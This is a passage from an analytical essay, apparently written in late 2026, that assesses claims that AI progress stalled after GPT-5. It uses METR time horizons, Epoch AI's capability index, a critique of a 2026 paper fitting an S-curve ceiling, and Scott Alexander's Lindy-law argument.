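A reviewer who had been using o3-pro had already seen 21 of the 24 points. Wildeford noted at the time in *GPT-5* that the model was level with Google's and xAI's on hard science questions and behind Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. When GPT-4 came out, people mostly compared it with GPT-3.5, because OpenAI had few serious competitors.

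The name "GPT-5" also raised expectations. Obsolete points out that OpenAI could have given that name to o3, announced in December 2024, and that it would probably have seemed better deserved. The model released in August would then have been an ordinary update.

Others compared GPT-5 with a forecast. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls having seen a reasonable case for very fast progress, in which the time horizon would reach eight hours by August. METR's estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes. Horizons had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically, so progress was faster than usual but still far short of the fast scenario.

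### Epoch AI's comparison with the previous generation

New Scientist had written that on many benchmarks GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 was smaller than GPT-4's gain over GPT-3. When Obsolete asked which ones, the reporter named MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Both were nearly saturated. GPT-4 had raised the MMLU score by 42 points, to 86%, so GPT-5 could have added at most 14 points.

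Epoch AI used different tests for each of the two generations and found dramatic gains both times. The table shows figures of this kind from Obsolete's article. Where GPT-4 itself has no score, the table uses a later and usually stronger version, which makes the gain look smaller than it was.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3 to GPT-4** | | |
| MMLU | 44% | 86% |
| HumanEval | 0% | 67% |
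| METR time horizon | 9 seconds | 5 minutes |
| **GPT-4 to GPT-5** | | |
| HumanEval | 67% | 93.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 2.8% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 65% |
| Difficult mathematics problems | 9.3% (GPT-4o) | nearly 97% (GPT-5 Pro) |
| METR time horizon | 5 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |

Even on HumanEval, GPT-5 solved 80% of the problems that GPT-4 had failed, a larger share than the 67% of GPT-3's failures that GPT-4 had solved.

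Epoch AI, which calls its method naive, looked for benchmarks that people in AI cited widely at the time, particularly ones on which the earlier model had struggled. Such tests leave a lot of room for improvement, so both steps were likely to look big, and the comparison can't show which was bigger. The comparison is still good evidence against a stall, because GPT-5 would have struggled on the same tests if models had stopped improving after GPT-4.

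The time horizon is a better way to compare the two steps because it uses one scale throughout. By Epoch AI's figures, it grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Obsolete takes this as a sign of a relative slowdown, but the first step took 34 months and the second 29, so the pace was about the same. The time horizon doubled every 6.6 months in the first step (5.2 doublings) and every 6.2 months in the second (4.6 doublings).

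### What users could notice

The complaints were sincere and numerous, but many had little to do with capability. ChatGPT users notice a model's tone, its speed and how many messages they are allowed. GPT-4o flattered people more than GPT-5 did. *GPT-5s are alive* quotes OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-5 did nearly three times better at avoiding flattery. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and others had become emotionally attached to GPT-4o.

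Users also weren't all judging the same model. "GPT-5" in ChatGPT was a set of models with a router, a program that chose which model answered each question. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the router switched people to smaller versions once they reached their usage limits. Readers can infer little about those smaller versions from the ECI score of 150.

Another problem with everyday questions is that they saturate, as benchmarks do. Suppose the ECI formula applies to single questions with a slope of 0.1, and that an everyday question has a difficulty of 100 and a hard one 150. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them.

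| Chance of a good answer | GPT-4 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday question | 93% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Hard question | 8% | 43% | 50% |

Going from o3 to GPT-5 would improve about one in 450 answers to everyday questions and one in 14 answers to hard ones. Someone who asks ten everyday questions a day would get a better answer roughly every six weeks, and would notice only if they knew the right answer. Altman made a similar point a week after the launch, when he said that models were still improving rapidly but had "already saturated the chat use case" (Axios, *Sam Altman*, 2025). He had an obvious reason to say that models were still improving, but he was also conceding that ChatGPT's basic use wouldn't get much better.

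People who set harder tasks gave mixed reports. A YouTube reviewer whom Newport cites got a much better chess game from GPT-5 than from an earlier reasoning model, but a worse birthday invitation than from GPT-4o. A commenter on Newport's blog post, a specialist with a PhD, said the reasoning version answered a puzzle from work with confident nonsense and fake references. A reader of Obsolete's article credited GPT-5 with helping to prove a new mathematical conjecture. A few such stories can't establish whether progress was fast or slow. Blind comparisons on tasks that the user can check would be much better evidence.

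Newport's best evidence about usefulness was Marcus's remark that he didn't hear many companies call the 2025 models a lot more useful than the 2024 ones. That is a fair challenge to the benchmarks, but Altman told reporters that business demand for OpenAI's models had doubled after the release.

### The next fifteen months

Six months after GPT-5, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 155.9 on the ECI. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its time horizon at 14.5 hours, according to akimakimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*. That is about four times the 3 hours 23 minutes that Epoch AI's page now lists for GPT-5, although estimates this long are very imprecise. GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon was only 6.5 hours, no better than that of the model before it, so someone who followed only OpenAI's time horizons would have seen no recent improvement.

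Twelve months after GPT-5, the ECI record was 162.5, a gain of 12.5 points. The average gain between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had been 10 points a year. Although that baseline is low because GPT-4 was so strong for its date, "steady but gradual" was still a fair description in August 2026. By 11 November, the record was 174. The frontier had gained 24 points in the 15 months since GPT-5, as much as in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

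For programmers the change came earlier and felt more sudden. The developer Simon Willison writes in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026) that before November 2025 he had to correct Anthropic's programming agent too often to use it every day. With Claude Opus 4.5, which came out that month, he found the results were usually right. In *November Inflection* (2026), a programmer with almost four decades of experience writes that he typed his last lines of code by hand in late 2025.

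In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison calls Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 incremental improvements that crossed "an invisible line". A small gain in accuracy can turn an agent that usually fails at long jobs into one that usually succeeds. If an agent gets each step of a 20-step job right 95% of the time, it finishes the whole job without an error 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it does so 82% of the time. Newport could be right about the models' gradual improvement but wrong about what using them would feel like.

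### Scoring the prediction

| Newport's expectation | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Steady but gradual advances | Steady, yes; gradual for a year, doubtful since |
| Regular but limited use by many people | Too vague to score |
| Dramatic change in programming and academia | Right about programming; partly right about academia |
| A few occupations might almost disappear | Open |
| Perhaps no massive disruption of the job market | Holding for software engineers |
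| Superintelligence may come to seem unserious | Wrong so far |

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that AI now writes essentially all the code at many companies. Those companies still need engineers, and software is shipping only moderately faster. That fits Newport's picture of a field that changes dramatically without losing jobs. In academia, the clearest change is in mathematics. Mukunda notes in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours.

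Newport's expectation about superintelligence has done worst. In November 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) argues that it would be wrong to dismiss such views, since AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take them seriously. They may all be mistaken, but Newport was predicting how people would come to see the idea, not whether it was correct.

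His article also includes a forecast by the technology analyst Ed Zitron, who called generative AI a "fifty-billion-dollar market, not a trillion-dollar market". Marcus agreed, though he allowed for "maybe a hundred" billion. By the end of 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were already earning at a rate of about $30 billion a year, so Zitron's $50 billion looks too small.

### How Newport and the forecasters changed their minds

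Newport hasn't retracted the article. In January 2026 he looked back at the failed promise that AI agents would join the workforce. *Why didn't AI “join the workforce” in 2025?* (2026) summarises his example of an agent that spent a long time failing to choose from a drop-down menu. By September, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he described agents as a fairly common technology that millions of software developers use every day with minimal issues. He still held that scaling language models won't produce superintelligence.

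林 (2026), in *紐波特質疑超級智慧路徑，焦點在AI能否自行研究*, summarises an essay that Newport published in November. Newport expects AI to keep improving at specific tasks, but he doubts that it can improve itself all the way to superintelligence, because data, computing power or the need for scientific breakthroughs could hold it back. This claim about an eventual limit is much harder to test over a year than the suggestion that AI might not get much better.

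He has some evidence for it. In October, a project called CRUX gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the research questions from two unpublished papers, with seven days and $10,000 of model use for each agent. The agents designed better experiments than earlier agents had, but the papers' authors still rejected both results. However, the test covered only two papers, and the authors knew that AI had done the work.

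Forecasters who expected rapid progress also became more cautious during 2025. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, reports that Metaculus's forecast for strong AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 over the year. His explanation partly supports Newport. Reasoning models had improved at mathematics and programming without becoming much better at tasks like booking a flight. More than two thirds of their gains seemed to come from longer thinking, which companies couldn't keep extending at the same rate because they didn't have enough chips. But Wiblin wasn't confident in this account, since companies had always found something else to scale up. He also pointed out that measured progress had stayed on course, with GPT-5 in the middle of the ECI's recent, faster trend.

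The new caution soon looked excessive. On 14 January, a forecaster who now works at METR made predictions for 2026. Within about two months, the forecaster wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the predictions about software already felt much too conservative. By November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had spent much of the previous year and a half arguing that models' inability to learn on the job limits their usefulness. He still thinks so in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published that month, but he expects superintelligence by 2030.

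## The 2026 paper that fitted a levelling-off curve to AI progress

Newport never said how slow "gradual" would be. A February 2026 paper is easier to check because its forecast is an equation. In its conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argue that METR's time horizons don't support exponential growth, even over short periods. They fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 frontier models and found that its midpoint had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

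### The ceiling

The curve is

h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the time horizon in minutes, d is the release date, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI formula. δ₁ sets how fast the curve rises, δ₂ moves it earlier or later, and γ sets its height.

The midpoint is the date on which the bracket equals zero. Since σ(0) is 1/2, the horizon on that date is γ/2. As time passes, σ approaches 1, so the horizon approaches γ. The ceiling, γ, is therefore twice the horizon at the midpoint, and anyone who knows the best models' horizon in June 2025 can calculate it.

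METR estimated at the time that o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 94 minutes and that Grok 4, released in July, had a horizon of 109 minutes. The curve must have been at about 100 minutes on 6 June, so its ceiling is about twice that, 200 minutes (3 hours 20 minutes). If the curve were right, no later model would have even a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a professional half a working day.

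The reported fit also limits how high the ceiling could be. The average squared error was 27.37 over 15 models, so the squared errors totalled 411 and no model could be more than about 20 minutes (the square root of 411) from the curve. The curve was past its midpoint, and so above half its ceiling, when Grok 4 was released. If Grok 4 was one of the 15 models, the curve was also no higher than about 129 minutes (109 + 20) on that date, so the ceiling was below about 258 minutes.

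### What the next models scored

The table compares METR's estimates with an S-curve and an exponential, both approximate reconstructions. All values are in minutes. The S-curve, 210 × σ(0.0085 × days since 6 June 2025), may differ slightly from the paper's own fit. The exponential doubles every 198 days, which is close to METR's long-run figure.

| Model | Released | METR's estimate | S-curve | Exponential |
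|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 50 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 80 | 60 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 109 | 120 | 80 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 130 | 90 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 | 170 | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 170 | 140 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 720 (new tasks) | 190 | 180 |

The S-curve fits the data well through GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and those data do show the slowdown it describes. From o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the horizon grew 1.84-fold in 217 days, a doubling time of about 250 days, compared with about 95 days from o1 to o3. Someone looking at METR's chart in late November 2025 had a reason to suspect that growth was tailing off.

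Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and removed most of that reason. Measured from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, the doubling time is about 137 days. METR added the model to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* on 19 December, weeks before the paper, according to the update log. But the model can't have been among the paper's 15, because its time horizon of 289 minutes is more than 20 minutes above the highest possible ceiling. Perhaps Ge and colleagues had collected their data earlier.

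Claude Opus 4.5 alone was weak evidence against the ceiling, because its interval was so wide that its true horizon could have been below 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, whose score METR published on 20 February, was stronger evidence. METR first estimated its horizon at 14.5 hours, but corrected a fitting mistake in March. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the corrected horizons as about 12.0 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.9 for GPT-5.2 and 4.9 for Claude Opus 4.5. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, and even the lower bound, 318 minutes, is well above 200.

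These later figures come from a different set of tasks, however. In January, METR (2026) had expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73 and removing 15. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed humans on only five of those and estimated the rest. The change moved some scores a lot:

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks, January 2026 | Change |
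|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's gain was the largest that METR reported. If the ceiling rose by as much, it would be 310 minutes instead of 200. That is still less than half of Claude Opus 4.6's score and just below the bottom of that score's interval.

In a note of 20 March, METR (2026) found that different reasonable ways of fitting the data could lower recent horizons by up to 35%, and that excluding publicly available tasks lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. With either change alone, the model's horizon would still be above 430 minutes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But such an error would also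 move the older models' horizons, and therefore the fitted ceiling. In the same analysis, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although a possible bias from METR using stronger people to time the harder tasks remains untested.

In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, the longest METR's tasks could reliably measure. That is nearly five times the 200-minute ceiling.

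### Why the S-curve had the smaller error

Ge and colleagues reported an average squared error of 27.37 for their S-curve and 339.93 for METR's exponential, which means the typical miss was about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 for the exponential. This gap is weaker evidence for the S-curve than it looks, because both errors were measured on AI models that the researchers had used to fit it. An S-curve has three adjustable numbers, one more than an exponential, and with a high enough ceiling it is practically identical to an exponential over any past period. If both fits minimise the same kind of error, the S-curve can therefore never do worse on the data used to fit it, even if growth is truly exponential.

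The two fits minimised different kinds of error, which tilted the comparison further. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so its error depends on the ratio between the predicted and estimated horizons. The S-curve fit minimises squared error in minutes, which depends mostly on the newest models because they have the longest horizons.

| Miss | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in logarithms |
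|---|---|---|
| Predicting twice GPT-4's 5.4 minutes | 29 | 0.48 |
| Predicting 10% more than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes | 299 | 0.009 |

The 10% miss is ten times as bad as the twofold miss when errors are scored in minutes, but only about one-fiftieth as bad when they are scored in logarithms. METR's line was never meant to do well when scored in minutes, and the paper concedes that the comparison isn't fair.

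In the reconstruction, nearly all of the exponential's squared error comes from four models, o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, all of which scored higher than it predicted. Growth had sped up since 2024, so an exponential fitted to every model since 2019 was too low at the end. The S-curve fitted better because it could rise more steeply through 2024 and early 2025. Its lower error therefore partly reflects a better description of an acceleration, and the levelling-off follows from the shape of the curve.

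So METR's long-run line was also a poor short-term forecast. It gave about 180 minutes for February 2026, slightly worse than the S-curve's 190. The paper's broader point that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile holds up quite well here, though the exponential forecast was too low. Extrapolating from the latest model at a recent growth rate worked better. METR's doubling time for models since 2024 was 109 days on the old tasks. At that rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes would grow to about 500 by February 2026, which is within the interval for Claude Opus 4.6.

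*I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast of that sort, made in mid-January. It started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of five hours and predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would be less than about 15 hours. Claude Mythos Preview passed 15 hours in May.

### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

METR explains on its page why it doesn't fit S-curves to its data: the early part looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", meaning ceilings. The formula shows how bad the problem is. Writing x for δ₁d + δ₂, the S-curve is γeˣ/(1 + eˣ), and the exponential it resembles at the start is γeˣ. Dividing one by the other gives

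S-curve / exponential = 1/(1 + eˣ) = 1 − h/γ

The S-curve starts out close to an exponential, then falls below it by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. A model with a 20-minute horizon is therefore 10% below the exponential if the ceiling is 200 minutes, and 1% below if it is 2,000 minutes. Estimates of a single model's horizon are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so no model with a 20-minute horizon can help to tell these ceilings apart.

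At 100 minutes the difference is larger, 50% against 5%, but still only about as large as the error in one score. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than that, because METR gives them largely the same tasks. Nearly all the evidence for a ceiling near 200 minutes therefore came from the four models released between April and November 2025. The fit used 15 models and six years of data, which made it look much better supported than it was.

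METR's data contain a test that doesn't require estimating a ceiling. On a logarithmic scale, an S-curve's growth rate is δ₁(1 − h/γ), which falls from the start, so its doubling time can only get longer. But the figures METR published on 29 January show the doubling time on the new tasks getting shorter, from 131 days for models since 2023 to 89 days for models since 2024. A single S-curve therefore fits the whole history badly, and anyone who proposes one has to explain the speed-up separately.

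Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the straight line on METR's chart could come from measuring ability in human time. They estimated each model's ability from its successes and failures, without converting the result into hours, and rescaled it to fit the same chart. The points were almost identical to METR's. Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth, and they stress that their statistical model, like METR's, can't build it into the scores because it doesn't use release dates.

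### The model with two curves

Ge and colleagues tried to account for the speed-up with a more elaborate model, which treats capability as the product of two S-curves, one for base capabilities and one for reasoning, each improving at its own rate. This fits the history better than one curve does, because the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 can start a new rise after the earlier one has slowed.

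Each curve is roughly exponential well before its midpoint, so multiplying the curves adds their growth rates. If base capability alone would double the horizon once a year and reasoning alone would double it twice a year, together they would double it three times a year, or every four months. Once base capability levels off, the doubling time lengthens to six months, and once reasoning levels off too, growth ends.

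The paper proves a general version for any number of S-curves whose midpoints are evenly spaced. Its bounds imply that the product grows at a rate roughly proportional to the number of curves that haven't yet levelled off, so a slowdown is certain if the list of curves is complete. The proof can't establish that the list is complete, or that the reasoning curve was near its top in early 2026.

A third source of growth, or a revival of the first, would change the forecast. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall steeply in February 2026, the month the paper came out. A model fitted to results from 2025 would have had little basis for predicting that. The use of AI in AI research could be a third source. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024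 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase.

The two-curve model and METR's exponential give similar projections until about 3 July 2026, after which the exponential keeps climbing and the two-curve model levels off. A reader in February therefore had to wait five months for any new result that could favour one over the other.

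The first evidence against the two-curve model came during the months when it agreed with its rival, because progress ran ahead of both. METR's long-run trend reaches about five hours in July 2026, or a little under eight if 55% is added to allow for the new tasks, as for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6 was already at 12 hours in February, and Claude Mythos Preview was at 16 or more in May.

Checking the levelling-off itself is harder, because METR added nothing to its old chart after May. The evidence since July comes from other measures:

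- The ECI record rose steeply between September and November.
- METR's update of 20 November uses tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. According to Newsroom America, it shows some capabilities still growing exponentially.
- METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the source of the doubled pace that Mowshowitz describes. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it could be read in more than one way.

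None of these is measured in minutes, as the original forecast was, and the third is difficult for outsiders to check. But they all point the same way, and a plateau beginning in July should have shown up in at least one of them by late November. Defenders of the two-curve model could say the paper predicts a plateau only in "the near future", which might include 2027. They would then need a new date and a new ceiling, because the old curve has already failed.

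### What the authors claimed

Ge and colleagues are more careful in the body of the paper than in its title. They write that they aim only to show that a plateau is a highly plausible alternative, not to give a rigorous forecast of their own or "irrefutable evidence" of one. They list the in-sample errors and the extra parameters as limitations. They also say that multiplying the two curves is critical to their theory and needs substantial work to validate, and that progress may have sources other than base capabilities and reasoning. They ask others to check which models forecast best as new data arrive.

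The paper deserves credit for these caveats, since few of the people who announced a plateau in the press gave as many. But they don't fit well with its claims. Calling a levelling-off curve a "highly plausible alternative" to exponential growth leaves open whether growth is exponential, while the title says it isn't. The abstract also states as a fact about 2025 that the midpoint "has already passed". Readers who saw only the title and that sentence would have come away with a much stronger claim than the paper could support.

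The paper's conclusion also raises the possibility that progress is linear. From o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the horizon grew by 79 minutes in 217 days. At the same number of minutes per day, it would have reached about 200 minutes by the release of Claude Opus 4.6, so a straight line misses by about as much as the S-curve does.

The curve could have been tested before publication by fitting it to the older models and checking how well it predicted the newest ones. Epoch AI compared curves this way two months later. The result would have been uncertain with so few models, but Claude Opus 4.5 was available as a test case.

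### Scott Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander used the paper as his main example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve). He accepts that every exponential eventually levels off. An epidemic, for example, levels off when it runs out of people to infect. But he complains that people keep expecting the levelling-off to start just as they look at the trend.

Alexander gives two older examples. In countries where birth rates have been falling steadily, the United Nations has repeatedly projected that the fall was about to slow, but the rates have kept falling. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* (which Alexander credits to a "World Energy Organization") projected year after year that new solar installations would level out, but they kept growing. He ranks Ge and colleagues first because the next model after their analysis landed so far above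 their curve.

The examples show that experts can make this mistake for years in a row, but not how often forecasts of levelling-off are wrong, because Alexander picked the examples for being wrong. Estimating that would require counting all such forecasts, including the correct ones. His own essay includes a trend that did level off, the airspeed record, which has stood at about 3,500 km/h for decades.

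The airspeed case also shows that a curve can be right about one technology and wrong about the whole field. Alexander describes three or four successive generations of aircraft engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits. An engineer who fitted an S-curve to propeller planes might have estimated their top speed correctly, and jets would still have broken the record. Pretraining without reasoning may have been a similar stage in AI. But the last generation of engines had no successor, because nobody had enough reason to pay for one, and reasoning models could also end up without one.

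### The rule that a trend lasts about as long again

Alexander thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what drives it. For people who can't, he recommends defaulting to Lindy's law, under which a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI to 2019, which gives it about another seven years, and puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%.

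That number follows from one assumption, that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. Let u be the fraction of its total duration that has passed, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the trend is a years old, its total duration is a/u. It will last at least t more years if a/u is at least a + t, which means that u is at most a/(a + t). So

chance of lasting at least t more years = a/(a + t)

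A seven-year-old trend has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting two more years and a 22% chance of ending sooner. When t equals a, the chance is one half, so the median is seven more years. Alexander also calls seven years the average, but the average of this distribution is infinite because a few trends last an extremely long time.

The answer depends heavily on when the trend is supposed to have begun:

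| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Ends within six months | Ends within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, when neural networks took over image recognition | 14 years | 3% | 13% |
| 2017, Alexander's earliest date | 9 years | 5% | 18% |
| 2019, the date he uses | 7 years | 7% | 22% |
| April 2024, when the ECI sped up | 2 years | 20% | 50% |

The last row is a problem for Alexander because he describes the rule as a prediction of when a trend "changes shape". By that definition, the 2019 trend ended when progress accelerated in 2024, so he should count the current trend's age from then. A two-year-old trend has an even chance of changing within another two years. But that change could be a further acceleration, so the chance of a slowdown is lower than any figure in the table, and the chance of a complete stall is lower still.

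Most claims of a plateau concern the next few months, so the six-month column is more relevant to them. With Alexander's start date, the rule gives them at most a 7% chance. Someone who claims that AI progress is stopping now therefore needs fairly strong evidence, even if they would be right to doubt that the trend will last until 2033.

### What is wrong with the rule

The assumption of a random moment is doubtful, because people write about METR's chart when growth has been spectacular or seems to falter. Either circumstance could make an approaching change more likely than the formula allows.

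The rule also makes a trend look safer as it gets older. This is reasonable for a book that people have read for centuries, but AI progress depends on inputs that become more expensive as they grow. Another seven years of growth at the recent 2.5-fold a year would multiply the computing capacity added each quarter by 2.5⁷, or about 610. Whether anyone could build and pay for that much depends on factories, electricity and revenue. There is plenty of evidence about these, but the formula uses only the trend's age. Better methods might keep progress going with less hardware, but we can't learn that from the trend's age either.

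Alexander would agree with much of this, since he offers the rule only to those who treat AI as a black box. He asks anyone who expects the trend to stop short of some level to explain their model and where other forecasters went wrong, or to say why they don't use the default. Ge and colleagues only partly meet the first demand. Their two-curve model includes two sources of progress, but they infer the date of the plateau from the shape of past scores, without estimating how much computing power or data either source has left.

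*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from the same month, comes closer. It reports that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the slowdown to reinforcement learning taking up a sizable fraction of spending on computing power by then. While that fraction is small, companies can increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their total budgets. If it starts at 2% of the total and grows tenfold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold, its share quadruples each year, from 2% to 8% to 32%, and would pass 100% the next year. Spending on reinforcement learning therefore has to slow towards the growth rate of the total budget.

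Those percentages are invented, but companies know the real ones and outsiders can estimate them. The forecast runs to the end of 2027 and could fail if the share stays small, or if the share becomes large but horizons still grow tenfold a year. Continued progress at the older rate would be consistent with the forecast, so a better model next month wouldn't refute it.

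## Epoch AI's 2026 test of whether progress had sped up

Ge and colleagues judged their S-curve by its error on the same models they used to fit it. On 16 April 2026, two months after their paper, Epoch AI published a comparison that fits each curve to early models and scores it on later ones. Epoch AI also asked the opposite question, whether progress had sped up.

### Four measures and eight curves

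Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in the ECI, with GPT-3.5 added so that the series starts in March 2022, and in the logarithm of METR's time horizon on the newer set of tasks. It also built two more indices, one from several collections of mathematics problems, ranging from competition questions to FrontierMath, and the other from WeirdML's machine-learning problems. Both use a formula like the ECI's but apply it to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks.

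It then fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, t is the number of years since the first model in the series, and the other letters are numbers that can be adjusted to fit the data.

| Curve | Formula | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | One steady rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One rate for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break | A steady rate, or one change of rate |
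| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | A very mild speed-up |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A rate that rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | A rate that rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | A rate that rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | A rise to infinity by the date t₀ |

For the time horizon, which Epoch AI put in logarithms, an exponential curve would mean that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

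The list contains no S-curve, and Epoch AI intended the last five curves to describe accelerating growth. Only the reasoning split and the piecewise line could have detected a slowdown. So the study mainly compares steady progress with several kinds of acceleration, and it didn't properly test a levelling-off like the one Ge and colleagues proposed.

### Predicting later models

For each measure, Epoch AI began with the models released up to a cut-off date, which was June 2024 for the ECI. It fitted a curve to those models, predicted the later ones and recorded the errors. It then added the next model and repeated these steps until the end of the data. It summarised the errors by their root mean square, which counts one large miss more heavily than several small ones.

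Epoch AI calculated the error for the next model and for all models within three, six, nine and twelve months. It chose six months as the main criterion to balance forecasting meaningfully far ahead against the few years of data available.

The scores that Epoch AI published up to December 2025 are enough to try the first step for the global line. By the end of June 2024 there had been six record-holders, from GPT-3.5 with 118.6 to Gemini 1.5 Pro with 132.3. A least-squares line through them rises 4.5 points a year. Two new record-holders came out in the next six months:

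| Model | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (September 2024) | 130.7 | 136.4 | 5.7 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 131.9 | 142.3 | 10.4 |

The root mean square error is √((5.7² + 10.4²)/2), or 8.4 points, which is more than half a year's progress at the pace that followed. Refitting the line with o1-mini included helps only a little. The slope rises to 5.5 points a year, but the prediction for o1 is still 8.5 points too low, because the line is also fitted to the models of 2022 and 2023.

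Epoch AI repeated the analysis on four versions of the data. One included only the record-holding models, and another included only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The other two had one value for every day, so that a company couldn't make progress look faster by releasing models more often. The broad conclusions were the same for all four. Epoch AI also checked whether the ranking of the curves changed when it left out one model or a tenth of the days.

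These are sensible precautions against a curve that matches the past by luck, but they don't protect against hindsight in the choice of curves. Reasoning models weren't on sale before September 2024, so a forecaster in June of that year couldn't have drawn a line for them. Epoch AI drew up its list in 2026, when it was widely known that reasoning models had pulled ahead.

### What the test found

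Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Across the three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. The line for reasoning models began with a one-off jump in performance and was roughly two to three times as steep as the line for other models.

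The split did only slightly better than the alternatives. On any single measure, several curves that keep getting steeper did about as well, so Epoch AI doesn't commit to a precise growth rate. If progress sped up once, next year's pace should be similar to last year's, but under the hyperbolic curve it would be much faster. The ECI record went from about 2 points below the straight trend line for reasoning models on 1 September 2026 to 6 points above it by 11 November, which hints at further acceleration.

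WeirdML showed no acceleration, and the global line predicted its results best. On WeirdML, models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. It also notes that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break in the trend.

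The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where companies have deliberately tried to improve their models and a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI also warns that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much, or at all.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI estimated that the ECI record rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, an acceleration of 90%. It also found that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that the data from before 2023 are very uncertain, and these data affect the estimated ECI rate before April 2024.

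Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, but its April date is five months before the first of them came out. The method may explain the early date. If the fit consists of two lines that have to meet, it can't show a sudden jump and will tend to turn one into a slope that starts too early. A reasoning split avoids this because its lines don't have to meet.

### Equal steps on a scale may not be equal gains

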